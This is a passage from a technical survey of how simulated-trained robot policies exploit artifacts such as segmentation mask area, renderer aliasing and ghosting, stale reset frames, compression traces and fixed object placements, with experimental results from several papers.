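The same border error causes a larger distance error when the cube is farther away. With a focal length of 640 pixels, the cube is 128 pixels wide at 20 cm, and a tenth of its area is a strip about 3.3 pixels wide around the edge. At 40 cm, the cube is only 64 pixels wide, so losing a strip of the same width removes almost a fifth of the mask and raises the distance estimate by 11%, to 44.6 cm. Flicker can also make a motionless cube seem to move. At ten frames a second, if the mask at 20 cm loses and regains a tenth of its pixels in alternate frames, the cube seems to move back and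 forth at 11 cm/s.

When masks are exact and the cube always has the same size and orientation, the area of its mask indicates its distance almost perfectly. Training will therefore probably make the policy rely heavily on mask area, even if the policy also receives depth.

Wang and colleagues suspect that their policy took a wider mask to mean a nearer object and made too little use of the depth image. They tried it on a Richardson retractor, which has a thicker, cylindrical handle and was absent from the training data. The robot grasped it in 29 of 50 attempts. In 15 of the 21 misses, the gripper closed before reaching the handle, which is consistent with their suspicion. This remains a conjecture because the new handle differed in shape as well as width. Widening the mask of the training retractor without changing its distance would test it directly.

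Mask area can also mislead a robot while it is learning. Shahriar and colleagues rewarded an arm according to the fraction R′ of the image that the target's mask covered:

reward = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

A mask covering 1% of the image earns a reward of 0.05, and one covering 20% earns 0.76. With exact masks in simulation, the arm learned to reach objects about as well as with a reward based on true distance. The team then trained a real arm from scratch with masks from Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description. False detections also earned rewards, and the arm pursued them instead of reaching for the objects. With another detector, Detic, it learned the task in 60,000 steps.

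### Finding a couch in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of using object labels on a wheeled robot. The robot started in an unfamiliar home and had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, TV or bed. It could drive forward 25 cm, turn by 30° or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 1 m of the right kind of object.

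The end-to-end method used a single network to turn sensor data into actions. Its inputs included color, depth and predicted segmentation images, and a recurrent layer served as its memory.

In the modular method, a segmentation model trained on photographs labeled the objects in each color image. The depth image gave the labeled pixels positions in space, and the program used these to build a top-down map of the home with 5 by 5 cm cells. A learned policy received this map instead of camera images and chose where to explore, and a conventional planner worked out the path. Once a cell was labeled as the target, the robot headed there. The classical method used the same kind of map but always explored the nearest unknown area.

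| Method | Simulation, 1,093 episodes | Six real homes, 60 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues attribute the difference to the policies' inputs. Simulated and real color images differ in countless details, but a map of labeled cells looks much the same in both. Small labeling errors also have little effect because the grid is coarse. At a distance of 3 m, one pixel of the robot's camera covers less than 5 mm, so a three-pixel error in an object's border shifts its outline on the map by less than a third of a cell.

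To show how much simulated and real images differ, the team measured the mean average precision (mAP) of segmentation models. A predicted mask counts as correct if its overlap with the true mask is at least half of the area the two cover together. Average precision combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of objects found, and mAP averages it over object types. A model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. A model trained on real images fell less, from 0.50 on real images to 0.35 on simulated ones.

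The modular system's apparent improvement on the real robot is partly due to flaws in the simulation. The benchmark's homes are 3D scans, and some objects in them are hard to recognize. Some objects were also never annotated. The benchmark counted 733 of the 1,093 episodes as successes, or 67%, and the team raised this to 81% by adding 157 episodes in which the robot had reached an unannotated object of the right kind.

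In one simulation test, giving the modular system exact masks instead of predicted ones raised its successes from 733 to 843, so prediction errors lowered its success rate by ten percentage points. The planner steers the robot toward any cell marked as the target, so a wrong label sends it to the wrong place regardless of how the exploration policy was trained. The drop therefore need not come from anything that policy learned to rely on.

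Five of the modular system's six failures in the real homes came from depth sensing. For example, noise closed off a doorway on the map, and a mirror produced a second bed behind the wall. The benchmark had assumed perfect depth. No failure came from segmentation, but this was partly luck, since the classical method used the same labeling system and three of its 12 failures came from segmentation errors.

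### Four variants whose ranking nearly reversed

Before the large test, Gervet and colleagues trained four variants of the end-to-end policy. They ran each ten times in one real home and ten times in a simulated copy of it.

| Variant | Camera settings in training | Segmentation model trained on | Policy trained by | Simulation benchmark | Simulated copy | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
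| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation only | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The team concludes that design choices that improve the simulated score can overfit to the simulator. The reversal fits that conclusion but rests on very few trials. Only the step from variant 2 to variant 3 isolates the segmentation model, and that step changed the outcome of one real episode. Even the difference between 0 and 3 successes in ten attempts would arise by chance about one time in five.

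The table also shows that the fall from 77% to 23% compares two different variants. Variant 1 scored 77%, but the robot in the six homes ran variant 4. Variant 4's score fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in the homes, which is still a large loss.

All four variants in the experiment learned from predicted masks rather than exact ones. They differed in the kind of image on which the segmentation model worked well. The policies also received the color and depth images directly, and either could have caused the failures. Gervet and colleagues suggest that future work test an end-to-end policy that receives labels instead of color.

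To measure whether simulation predicts what happens on the robot, the team used the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). For each episode, let x be 1 if the policy succeeds in the simulated home and 0 if it fails, and let y be the same for the real home. The coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the two:

SRCC = cov(x, y) / (σ_x × σ_y)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. A value of 1 means the same episodes succeed in both homes, and 0 means the simulated outcome does not help predict the real one. The published values are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 for variants 1 to 4, and 0.70 for both the modular and the classical method.

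These values cannot all be correlations. Variants 1 and 2 failed every real episode, so σ_y is zero and the correlation is undefined. Their 0.20 and 0.30 equal the share of episodes that ended the same way in the simulated and real homes. If the modular system's 0.70 is also such a share, then, given its eight simulated and nine real successes, no episode failed in both homes, and the correlation would be about −0.17. A simulator can predict a success rate fairly well without predicting which episodes will fail.

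### Has the problem shrunk?

Soon after that study, exact masks still made a large difference. *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which a robot fetches household objects and puts them down elsewhere. Performance dropped substantially when Detic's masks replaced exact ones, and the paper's methods succeeded in 20% of real trials. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) reports on a competition based on this benchmark. One team found that every skill's success rate fell sharply when policies trained on exact masks had to use Detic's, so it added a second segmentation system and object tracking to bring the labels closer to those in training.

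Results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly better. Shahriar and colleagues trained a policy with exact masks to move an arm's gripper toward an object, then used masks from Grounding DINO on a real arm. The policy succeeded in 89% of simulated trials and 96% of 25 real trials with familiar objects. The task was fairly easy because the gripper only had to come within 15 cm of the object. The masks were also plain rectangles around the object, so they had no ragged outlines. The team did not test missing regions or flicker separately.

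In *Video2Policy* (2025), a policy that received segmentation masks instead of color images lifted objects in 72% of simulated trials and 47% of real ones. A person had pointed out the object in the first frame, so the segmentation model, SAM 2, only had to track it. The masks may account for only part of the gap between simulated and real results, because the real objects also differed from the simulated ones, and one of them, a piece of bread, was soft.

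Wang and colleagues' policy lost little performance when it moved from exact masks in simulation to SAM 3's masks on the robot, although the task requires precise grasping. To prepare the policy for bad masks, they left only 15% of the training samples clean. In the others, they enlarged or shrank the mask, made its border wavy, cut holes in it or added false patches showing clutter. Near the moment of grasping, they sometimes blanked the images. This damage makes mask area a less accurate cue in training, so the policy should rely on it less. They did not train a version on undamaged masks, so it is unclear how much the damage helped.

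*SkyDreamer* reports a similar result at high speed. Its developers deliberately kept their weak segmentation model to test how well the policy tolerated poor segmentation, and the drone still completed every lap on the small real tracks without crashing.

Geng and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using a system that handles moving objects. It takes four past masks of the target, predicts eight future ones, and uses them to guide a model that generates the coming video frames and the robot's actions. The team trained the system on exact masks for 35 simulated tasks, then ran 3,500 trials each with exact masks, masks from SAM 3 and masks from Grounded SAM 2, changing nothing else. The system kept most of its performance with either segmentation model, succeeding in 43.5% of trials with SAM 3 and 41.4% with Grounded SAM 2.

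Despite this tolerance, the policy still relied on the masks. On ten of the tasks, the team changed only the predicted future masks. Success was 47.3% with the normal predictions, 32.0% with blank masks and 20.9% when the current mask was repeated as if the object had stopped. A mask that wrongly stayed in place was therefore worse than a blank one. A tracker that loses an object and keeps returning its last mask could cause the same kind of error.

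A policy trained with exact object masks does not always come to depend on them. *Find the Fruit* (2025) trained a policy to reach fruit hidden among leaves and gave it an exact fruit mask as an extra input. The mask made learning faster, but removing it at test time had a negligible effect. The policy had learned to find the fruit from color, depth and the robot's joint positions.

Worse labels on the robot are now a much smaller problem for a single visible object that a person can name or point to. The size of the improvement is uncertain because every robot test changed the physics, lighting and camera along with the masks. Replacing the simulator's masks with predicted ones in simulation isolates the effect of the masks, but it may exaggerate the harm from prediction errors, since segmentation models trained on photographs are less accurate on rendered images. It also omits conditions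 in real rooms that cause segmentation errors. In *ExoGS* (2026), a module that directs the policy's attention to segmented objects narrowed the gap between simulation and reality, but colored lighting and drastic background changes still disrupted the segmentation and noticeably lowered success.

### The case for masks and maps

Masks and maps are abstractions. An abstraction φ turns a camera image o into a simpler representation φ(o), and the policy acts only on φ(o). The abstraction helps with transfer if φ(o) keeps the information the task requires and has nearly the same distribution in simulation as on the robot, even though the images differ.

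A filter also removes every rendering artifact in the part of the image it masks out. The retractor experiments show how much this can matter. The policy trained on whole images mostly failed on the robot, and 29 of its 39 misses there were collisions before the grasp began. With the mask, there was one such collision in 50 attempts. Artifacts on the object itself still pass through the filter, but a map of labels removes those too.

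Abstraction also makes it easier to use real data. A segmentation model can learn from ordinary photographs, without a robot or demonstrations of the task. Gervet and colleagues add that an engineer can replace the segmentation model in a modular system without retraining the rest, whereas the end-to-end policy had to be retrained for each new segmentation model. They also say that an engineer can inspect the modular system's map to find out why the robot went wrong.

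### The case against them

The main objection is that a filter removes things the robot needs. Qi and Yang compared five uses of masks in seven simulated settings. They trained every mask-based policy on exact masks and tested it on masks from Grounding DINO and SAM. One task, placing a can, had two versions, one of which included an obstacle that could block the direct path.

| Use of the mask | Average, new positions | Average, added clutter | Can, no obstacle | Can, with obstacle |
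|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the image | 8.1% | 6.3% | 19% | 0% |
| Filter on 3D points | 28.6% | 16.4% | 84% | 7% |
| No mask | 50.7% | 41.0% | 82% | 75% |
| Additional input | 55.9% | 36.8% | 82% | 77% |
| Prompt on the features | 60.7% | 59.7% | 86% | 83% |

The last two columns show results for new positions without added clutter. The policy with filtered 3D points placed the can as reliably as the others when there was no obstacle, but did worse when there was one because the filter had deleted it along with the background. An engineer could add obstacles to the mask, but would have to know in advance what might get in the way.

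Showing the policy the whole scene did not always prevent failures. With added clutter, the success rate on the obstacle task fell from 77% to 3% for the policy that received the mask as an additional input, but only from 83% to 80% for the one with prompts. Qi and Yang did not repeat the tests with exact masks, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from faulty masks and how much from the clutter itself.

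A second objection is that a policy cannot correct an error in the only information it receives. *Mask World Model* (2026) compared two systems that predict how object masks will change. One drew the future masks and used a separate model to derive actions from them, succeeding in 81.0% of trials. The other derived actions from the network's internal features without drawing the masks, succeeding in 91.8%. *Mask World Model* attributes the difference to errors passed on from the drawn masks, although the two systems also selected their actions differently.

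A map with 5 cm cells is detailed enough for a robot to stop within a meter of a couch, but too coarse for it to close a gripper on a 4 cm cube. Maps also depend on depth to put each label in the right place, so perfect labels would not have prevented the failures at mirrors and doorways.

Prompts avoid the loss of information, but they expose the policy to the renderer's artifacts again, because it receives the whole image. Qi and Yang tested only in simulation, where the same renderer drew the training and test images, so their results do not show whether a policy that uses prompts would transfer to a robot. The retractor policy that received whole images failed to transfer.

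The filter that made the retractor policy work on the robot also removed the surgeon's hand from the policy's input. The policy therefore avoids the hand only indirectly, by reaching for the part of the shaft that the hand leaves uncovered. In 50 attempts with the training retractor, the robot touched the hand once. Wang and colleagues recommend adding active collision monitoring.

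## What hidden information can a rendered image carry?

A policy that receives the whole camera image also receives the fine patterns that the renderer leaves in it. Some of these patterns depend on where the cube is, or where it was a moment ago, and a person would overlook most of them. It is less certain that robot policies use these patterns than that they use perfect depth, because the argument is based on how renderers work and on experiments with image classifiers and image translators rather than with robot policies. NVIDIA's documentation and users' reports describe flawed images but don't test how a policy responds to them.

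### Staircases along slanted edges

When a fast renderer draws a cube on a table, it samples one point in each pixel, usually the center. If that point lies on the cube, the whole pixel gets the cube's color, and otherwise it gets the table's. If one edge of the cube is nearly vertical and shifts one pixel to the right for every eight rows down, the renderer draws it as a staircase that runs straight down for eight pixels, steps one pixel to the right, and repeats.

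The rows in which the steps occur depend on the edge's exact position. In row r, the edge is at

x(r) = x₀ + r/8

and the staircase steps sideways whenever x(r) passes the center of a pixel. If the cube moves an eighth of a pixel to the right, x(r) reaches each center one row earlier, so every step moves up by one row. The pattern therefore gives the edge's position to within an eighth of a pixel, even though each pixel shows only cube or table.

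This is a large gain in precision for a coarse image. An image 128 pixels wide with a 90° view has a focal length of 64 pixels, so at a distance of 20 cm one pixel covers about 3.1 mm and an eighth of a pixel covers about 0.4 mm. An exactly vertical edge doesn't provide this extra precision, because its image stays the same until the edge passes a column of pixel centers, and then the whole column changes at once.

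The staircase is an example of aliasing, which occurs when samples are too far apart to represent a pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard condition for avoiding it. With s evenly spaced samples, the pattern must contain no frequencies of s/2 or higher. Fourteen smooth stripes across a row of 16 pixels violate this condition, and their samples look exactly like those of two broad stripes. A perfectly sharp edge contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no number of pixels is enough to avoid aliasing.

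In a real camera, the lens blurs the edge before the light reaches the sensor, and each pixel collects light over an area instead of at a point. If the cube covers 30% of a pixel, the pixel's color is roughly 30% cube and 70% table. The edge pixels change gradually from one color to the other down the eight rows. These mixed colors also show where the edge is, often more precisely than the staircase does. If cube and table differ by 100 brightness levels and the sensor noise is 2 levels, a single edge pixel gives the edge's position to within about a fiftieth of a pixel.

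The real camera thus captures the same fact as the aliased render, but in a different form. A network that learned to find the cube from the rows where the steps occur has no steps to use on the robot, and it wasn't trained to use the mixed colors.

Taking more samples per pixel makes the simulated edge smoother, but with four samples, an edge pixel still has only five possible mixtures. According to the documentation for the Unity game engine, its version of this method handles triangle edges better than the engine's other options, but it leaves aliasing in textures and highlights and takes more computing power on most hardware.

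Neural networks can also produce aliasing, because many shrink an image by keeping only every second value. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba illustrate this with a simple system that computes brightness differences between neighboring pixels, then discards every second result. A fine pattern that changes the image by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, completely changes the output. When they reduced the aliasing inside two standard image classifiers, the classifiers became harder to fool with faint patterns designed for that purpose. Networks can therefore respond strongly to fine pixel patterns. But an attacker chooses such a pattern for maximum effect, while a staircase arises by chance, so the result doesn't show that a policy would learn to use one.

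### Different ways of resizing

The program that resizes the images can create a similar difference. To save time, an engineer might have the simulator render images at 128 by 128 pixels, while the robot's camera takes 640 by 640 images that the program shrinks to that size. If the program averages each block of 25 pixels, edges become soft and independent sensor noise falls to a fifth. If it keeps only one pixel from each block, the noise stays at full strength and edges look more like the simulator's jagged ones. Rendering at 640 by 640 and shrinking both kinds of image with the same program removes the mismatch, but the simulator has to compute 25 times as many pixels.

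Pretrained image networks retain traces of such processing in the features they compute from an image. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) processed photographs in various ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the features alone, testing 47 networks. For some networks trained to match images with captions, the classifier identified which of three amounts of resizing had been applied in more than 80% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. It had more difficulty identifying which of four interpolation methods had been used for the resizing, but with the best networks it still did well above chance.

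A policy built on such a network therefore receives information about how a program resized its images. If the same program resized every simulated image, this information cannot predict the right action, so the policy gains nothing from using it. The policy may still perform worse on real images because their features differ, but that would be distribution shift, not a shortcut. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) created the conditions for a shortcut by correlating the amount of resizing with what a photograph showed. The stronger this correlation, the more sensitive the trained classifier became to resizing.

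### Ghosts of earlier frames

Staircases reveal where an object is now. Temporal anti-aliasing and some denoisers, which blend each frame with earlier ones, can also reveal where it was. The simplest form of blending keeps a fixed share of the past. In an illustrative renderer that keeps 90%, the displayed image is

shown(t) = 0.1 × new(t) + 0.9 × shown(t − 1)

Suppose the simulator moves the cube from the left side of the table to the right in a single step. After one frame, 90% of the cube's old image remains. After 10 frames, or a sixth of a second at 60 frames per second, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) remains and the new image has reached 65%. At the greatest possible brightness difference, the remnant, called a ghost, takes 53 frames to fade to less than one of 255 brightness levels, but a person would stop noticing it well before that.

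One still image therefore shows where the cube was, and the strength of the ghost shows how long ago. If the cube moves steadily, it leaves a fading trail that shows its direction and speed, with the position from k frames ago weighted by 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ. A real camera also blurs a moving cube, but only over its exposure time, so a photograph with a 10-millisecond exposure contains no light from a sixth of a second earlier.

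Ghosts can also reveal hidden objects. When the gripper moves in front of a motionless cube, the cube's old image may briefly remain visible through the gripper. A student policy trained to copy a teacher with privileged state can use such traces to lower its imitation loss.

Unlike the one in this example, actual renderers usually estimate how each surface has moved, shift the old pixels to match, and discard those that no longer fit. Ghosts remain where this fails. Isaac Lab's *Configuring RTX Rendering Settings* explains that DLSS, the default method, reconstructs each image from several lower-resolution ones, using motion data and feedback from earlier frames. The guide says that ghosting and errors on newly visible surfaces can occur when the simulator renders many cameras together. It describes a setting to reduce both but recommends it only as a last resort because of possible side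 effects.

The problem is worse for the small images typical of robot learning, because DLSS loses quality at low resolution. The guide recommends at least 100 by 100 pixels per camera, but the sample images in Isaac Lab's camera documentation are 80 by 80. For smaller images, the guide suggests DLAA, which is slower but produces higher quality.

NVIDIA's *Replicator Troubleshooting*, a guide to the company's tool for generating training images, reports that ghosting occurs especially when objects move or the lighting changes considerably. It recommends rendering extra frames before saving each image until the ghosts disappear. The guide also warns that anti-aliasing can add noise to simulated depth images, so depth that an engineer believes to be perfect may contain noise from the renderer. In an older NVIDIA renderer, one setting controls how much earlier frames influence the image. Values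 that give a smoother image may increase ghosting, according to NVIDIA's *RTX Real-Time Settings*.

A user encountered the problem in a standard cube-lifting task for the Franka arm. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Turn offasset fading when changed*, the user describes a murky effect around the cube and says that the saved camera images sometimes showed the cube's outline at its previous position. The user was running Isaac Sim 4.5, and a second user had the same trouble in version 5.0. The participants traced it to the default denoiser and anti-aliasing method. Turning off the denoiser and switching to FXAA, another anti-aliasing method, removed the ghosts in both versions. Turning off anti-aliasing completely also works, but it brings back the jagged edges.

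Neither the thread nor NVIDIA's documentation reports what a policy did with these images. To find out, an experimenter could move the cube to the same spot twice, once from the left and once from the right, so that only the ghost would differ between the two images. If the policy received a single image and no other information about the past, a consistent difference in its actions would show that it used the ghost.

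### Images left over from the previous episode

When an episode ends, the simulator resets the scene by moving the arm and the cube to new starting positions, but the first camera image after the reset can still show the old scene. According to Isaac Lab's *Known Issues* page, this happens because the renderer updates its images only when the simulation next moves forward. A setting described in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env_cfg* renders the scene again after each reset, but it is off by default because it slows down the simulation.

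If the simulator chooses each starting position independently, the old image contains no information about where the cube is now. It mainly adds wrong examples, which pair a picture of the old scene with an action for the new one. With one outdated image per 250-step episode, this affects 0.4% of the examples. But the image also reveals that an episode has just begun. If the teacher always starts with the same movement, the student could learn to make that movement whenever the picture shows a completed task.

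Isaac Lab's developers report that in an earlier simulator, outdated values after resets could seriously affect learning when episodes ended often, and that the problem shrank as the agent improved. Their remark covers all outdated values, including contact readings and the positions of the arm's segments, so it doesn't show how much outdated images contribute.

Rendering once more may not be enough if the renderer also blends frames. In the illustrative renderer, 90% of the old scene would remain after one new frame, and it would take 22 frames to bring this below 10%. peterd-NV (2025) reported that tasks with cameras still showed ghosting under DLSS after one extra frame, and proposed a change to Isaac Lab's code, *Add parameter to specify number of rerenders after environment reset*, that lets engineers choose how many extra frames to render. The proposal also mentions plans to discontinue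 anti-aliasing methods other than DLSS, which could eventually rule out the forum users' solution.

Another developer objected to the extra rendering. Isaac Lab renders all its parallel scenes together, so a reset in one scene would trigger extra frames for all of them. With 512 scenes and 250-step episodes that end at different times, about two scenes reset per step on average, so almost every step would need extra frames. The developer noted that some training runs use more than 10,000 scenes.

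Such errors can also disappear and return as the software changes. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 4.2.0 list a fix for a one-frame delay between simulation and rendering. In *Fixes Kit camera rendering when running headless*, a later proposed fix for Isaac Lab, peterd-NV (2026) reported that a recent change had caused incorrect camera images, particularly after resets, when the simulator ran without a display window. Training servers usually run the simulator this way. An engineer can check for the problem by moving the cube a long way at a reset and saving the first few images.

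### A source image hidden in its translation

Ghosts and staircases would matter little if networks ignored signals too faint for people to see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a case in which two networks learned to communicate through such a signal. CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style to another without matching pairs of examples. One network, F, translates in one direction, and another, G, translates back. Two further networks judge whether the translations look genuine, and an additional loss requires each image to survive the round trip:

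loss = ‖ G(F(x)) − x ‖ + ‖ F(G(y)) − y ‖

Here x is an image in the first style and y an image in the second.

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The network F, which turns photographs into maps, drew the roof as a plain gray area, yet G restored the dots almost perfectly when it turned the map back into a photograph. When the team increased the map's local contrast, a fine pattern became visible in areas that had looked empty.

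They then added random noise to the maps before translating them back. Noise with a standard deviation of about 3 out of 256 brightness levels changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels had little effect. These results show that G relied mainly on a faint, fine-grained signal rather than on the visible map.

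The loss made this signal useful because many different photographs correspond to the same map, which shows neither roof colors nor individual trees. F could draw a convincing map and also preserve the photograph only by putting the extra details where the judging network did not penalize them. In another test, the team edited a tree into a photograph at two different places, measured how each edit changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. G then produced a photograph with both trees.

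Robotics researchers use the same kind of translator to make simulated images look like photographs before training a policy on them. If F softens the cube's staircase edges and adds grain, it may encode the exact staircase in the grain, because G still has to recover the original render. The translated image would look free of rendering artifacts but still contain them, and a policy could learn to use them. The hidden signal would be especially useful when F draws the cube slightly out of place, because the teacher's action fits the original position.

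The translator cannot add privileged state missing from the original render, and training gives it less pressure to hide information when the photographs are at least as detailed as the renders. The maps were an extreme case because they could show much less detail than the photographs. Chu and colleagues did not train a policy, and G had an advantage that a policy lacks, since the two networks trained together and could adapt to each other. Adding slight noise to the translated images or compressing them as JPEGs would be an easy precaution, although a translator trained with the same noise might learn a code that survives it.

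### Compression settings as a clue to the answer

In CycleGAN, one network creates the hidden signal for another. Stojnić and colleagues tested whether a network also learns to use a faint signal that is already in its training data. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. They then compressed every photograph, using its class's combination with probability p and a random one otherwise. The settings ranged from unrelated to the class at p = 0% to a strong clue at p = 100%.

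As p increased, the trained network became more sensitive to compression, and at high values it classified ordinary test photographs less accurately. When the team compressed the test photographs using the same pairing as in training, accuracy rose with p. The photographs showed the same things in both tests, so the compression caused the difference. At p = 100%, the network's features for two example classes were almost completely mixed, and they clustered by JPEG settings instead of by class.

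Learning to use compression also made the network more sensitive to other traces, such as resizing and camera make. Information about processing weakened in the deepest layers of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, but it kept getting stronger in those layers when the training images' compression was strongly linked to their class.

Stojnić and colleagues measured how much such traces interfere with recognition by classifying each test photograph according to its most similar examples. In one condition, examples of the correct class had the same processing as the test photograph and all others had different processing. In the other condition, this was reversed. They measured interference as the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, so a network that ignored processing would score zero. For the type of camera, they used a similar measure based on finding matching photographs.

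The next table shows how two remedies affected a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, where compression and class are only weakly related. One remedy applied random color changes, grayscale conversion and blur to the training images. The other added a layer after training that makes JPEG settings harder to identify from the features.

| Remedy | Interference from JPEG (points) | From resizing (points) | From camera type (points) | Classification accuracy |
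|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Color changes, grayscale and blur | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Both remedies lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Blur alone reduced the interference from processing but had little effect on traces of the camera. The loss could be greater for a robot, because grayscale images are useless for picking the red cube from a group of colored ones, and blur removes detail that a precise grasp may require.

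The experiment supports one part of the argument about robot policies, that a network will use an invisible signal if the signal predicts the right answer. The signal must also vary with the right action. Compression settings in a simulator normally don't, because the engineer saves every image the same way, but they could if an engineer combined demonstrations of different tasks from collections with different settings. Staircases and ghosts do vary with the scene, since the cube's position and movement determine them. The argument still lacks an experiment that connects the two parts in a trained robot policy.

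The choice of pretrained network could also matter. Ramos and colleagues found that networks trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most information about processing. With 95% of each photograph covered, a classifier using these networks' features still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. DINOv2, one of the encoders in Rasool and colleagues' depth experiments, is among the least sensitive to processing. Its training included images altered by color changes, grayscale conversion and blur.

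Images from a generative model can also carry these traces. Stojnić and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, saved them all with the same high-quality settings, and trained a network on them. The network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion had reproduced traces from its own training images, including the links between those traces and what the images show.

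### Goal markers in the camera's view

Some leaked state is easy to see. While developing a task, an engineer may display a colored sphere where the robot should put the cube. If the simulated camera also renders the sphere, the policy only has to move toward it, but the real table has no sphere.

A marker can also be a legitimate part of a task. *DMC-VB*, by Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, provides recordings of a simulated four-legged robot (an "ant") walking through mazes to a green sphere. The start and goal positions are random, and nothing else in the maze indicates the goal. The team also rendered the same camera views with the sphere hidden, so the two versions differ only in the marker.

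Ortiz and colleagues did not test a policy trained with the sphere on views without it. In their mazes, that policy would obviously fail, because an ant that cannot see the sphere has no way to find out where to go. The test would be more informative if the goal were a visible bowl with a marker floating above it. A policy that failed without the marker either would not have learned to find the bowl or would be confused by the marker's absence. Moving the marker away from the bowl would distinguish these explanations, because a policy that relied on the marker would follow it.

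The team used the hidden-goal views to train an image network on many journeys to random hidden goals. They then trained a policy on ten demonstrations, all from the same start to the same hidden goal. The earlier training improved the policy's performance. The images never showed the goal, but the policy could learn where to go because the goal was in the same place in every demonstration.

### Placements so regular that no image is needed

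The same thing can happen by accident when a benchmark always places an object at the same spot. This regularity comes from the scene and would remain with a perfect camera, so it is not strictly a rendering artifact. But it can make a policy appear to use vision when it has only learned a location.

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, found such a regularity in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In each of the ten tasks in one part, LIBERO-Object, the arm has to pick up a particular grocery item and put it in a basket. According to the task files, the item's position should vary within a 5 by 5 cm square, but in the starting scenes supplied with the benchmark it varied by at most 1.9 cm. In six tasks, the item was always at the same point, apart from rounding in the last digit. The scenes in the other three parts covered their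 stated areas.

To measure this, the team defined the placement radius, which is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions:

R = min over c of ( max over s of ‖ x(s) − c ‖ )

Here x(s) is the object's position in starting scene s, and c is the center of the circle. R is the smallest distance for which a single remembered position can be within R of every starting position. The average radius was 0.30 cm for the items in LIBERO-Object and between 1.48 and 3.10 cm for the target objects in the other parts. The ten items also shared just two places on the table, 22 cm apart.

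Allada and colleagues then tested whether a robot could succeed without images. They ran a fixed pick-and-place program with target positions from three sources: a lookup table of each task's average position, which used no image; a trained predictor; and the item's true starting position. On one task, they compared the supplied scenes with new ones in which the item's position varied across the whole stated square.

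| Source of the target position | Supplied scenes | Scenes with the stated variation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, no image | 25 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Trained predictor | 19 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| True position | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |

The lookup table's success rate fell from 83% to 33%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). The program succeeded in every new scene when it received the true position, so the lookup table failed because the position it gave was wrong, not because the new scenes were too hard.

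The size of the drop is plausible. A random point in a 5 by 5 cm square is on average about 1.9 cm from the center. In a separate test on two tasks, the team shifted the grasp position in the supplied scenes. The arm succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts at one task and 5 of 10 at the other when the shift was 2 cm, and it always failed when the shift was 4 cm.

This is direct evidence that a high score on the task did not require vision. It doesn't show that any trained policy had memorized the positions. The comparison also covered only one task and one hand-written control program. The trained predictor's drop from 19 to 13 successes could be due to chance. Even a clear drop could have meant either that the predictor had learned the usual position or that items in unfamiliar places confused it.

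## How do policies come to depend on simulated colors, textures and lighting?

Unless an engineer programs variation, a simulator repeats colors and lighting exactly, just as LIBERO-Object repeats its starting positions. A cube is the same red in every episode, the same wood pattern covers the same part of the table, and one lamp shines from the same direction. Shadows fall the same way each time or are switched off.

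### How color alone can locate the cube

Suppose the simulated cube has red, green and blue values of (200, 40, 40) on a scale from 0 to 255, and everything else is gray. A policy can then find the cube by subtracting green from red at each pixel, keeping the pixels where the difference exceeds 100, and averaging their positions. In an image 128 pixels wide, a 4 cm cube at a distance of 20 cm covers about 13 by 13 pixels, and this rule returns their center without using the cube's shape.

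In a real room with half as much light, the cube's color might become (100, 20, 20). The difference would drop to 80, and the rule would fail to detect the cube. If the light matches the simulation but a red mug that looks the same size stands 60 pixels to the side, the average falls halfway between the two objects, 30 pixels from the cube's center. At about 3.1 mm per pixel, the gripper would miss the center by more than 9 cm.

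The real cube is also red, so color is a valid way to locate it. The artifact is that in simulation, the cube's pixel values never change and nothing else in the image has them.

A fixed lamp can also reveal how the cube is turned. For the upright sides of a matte cube, the standard shading formula is

brightness = B × cos(θ − φ)

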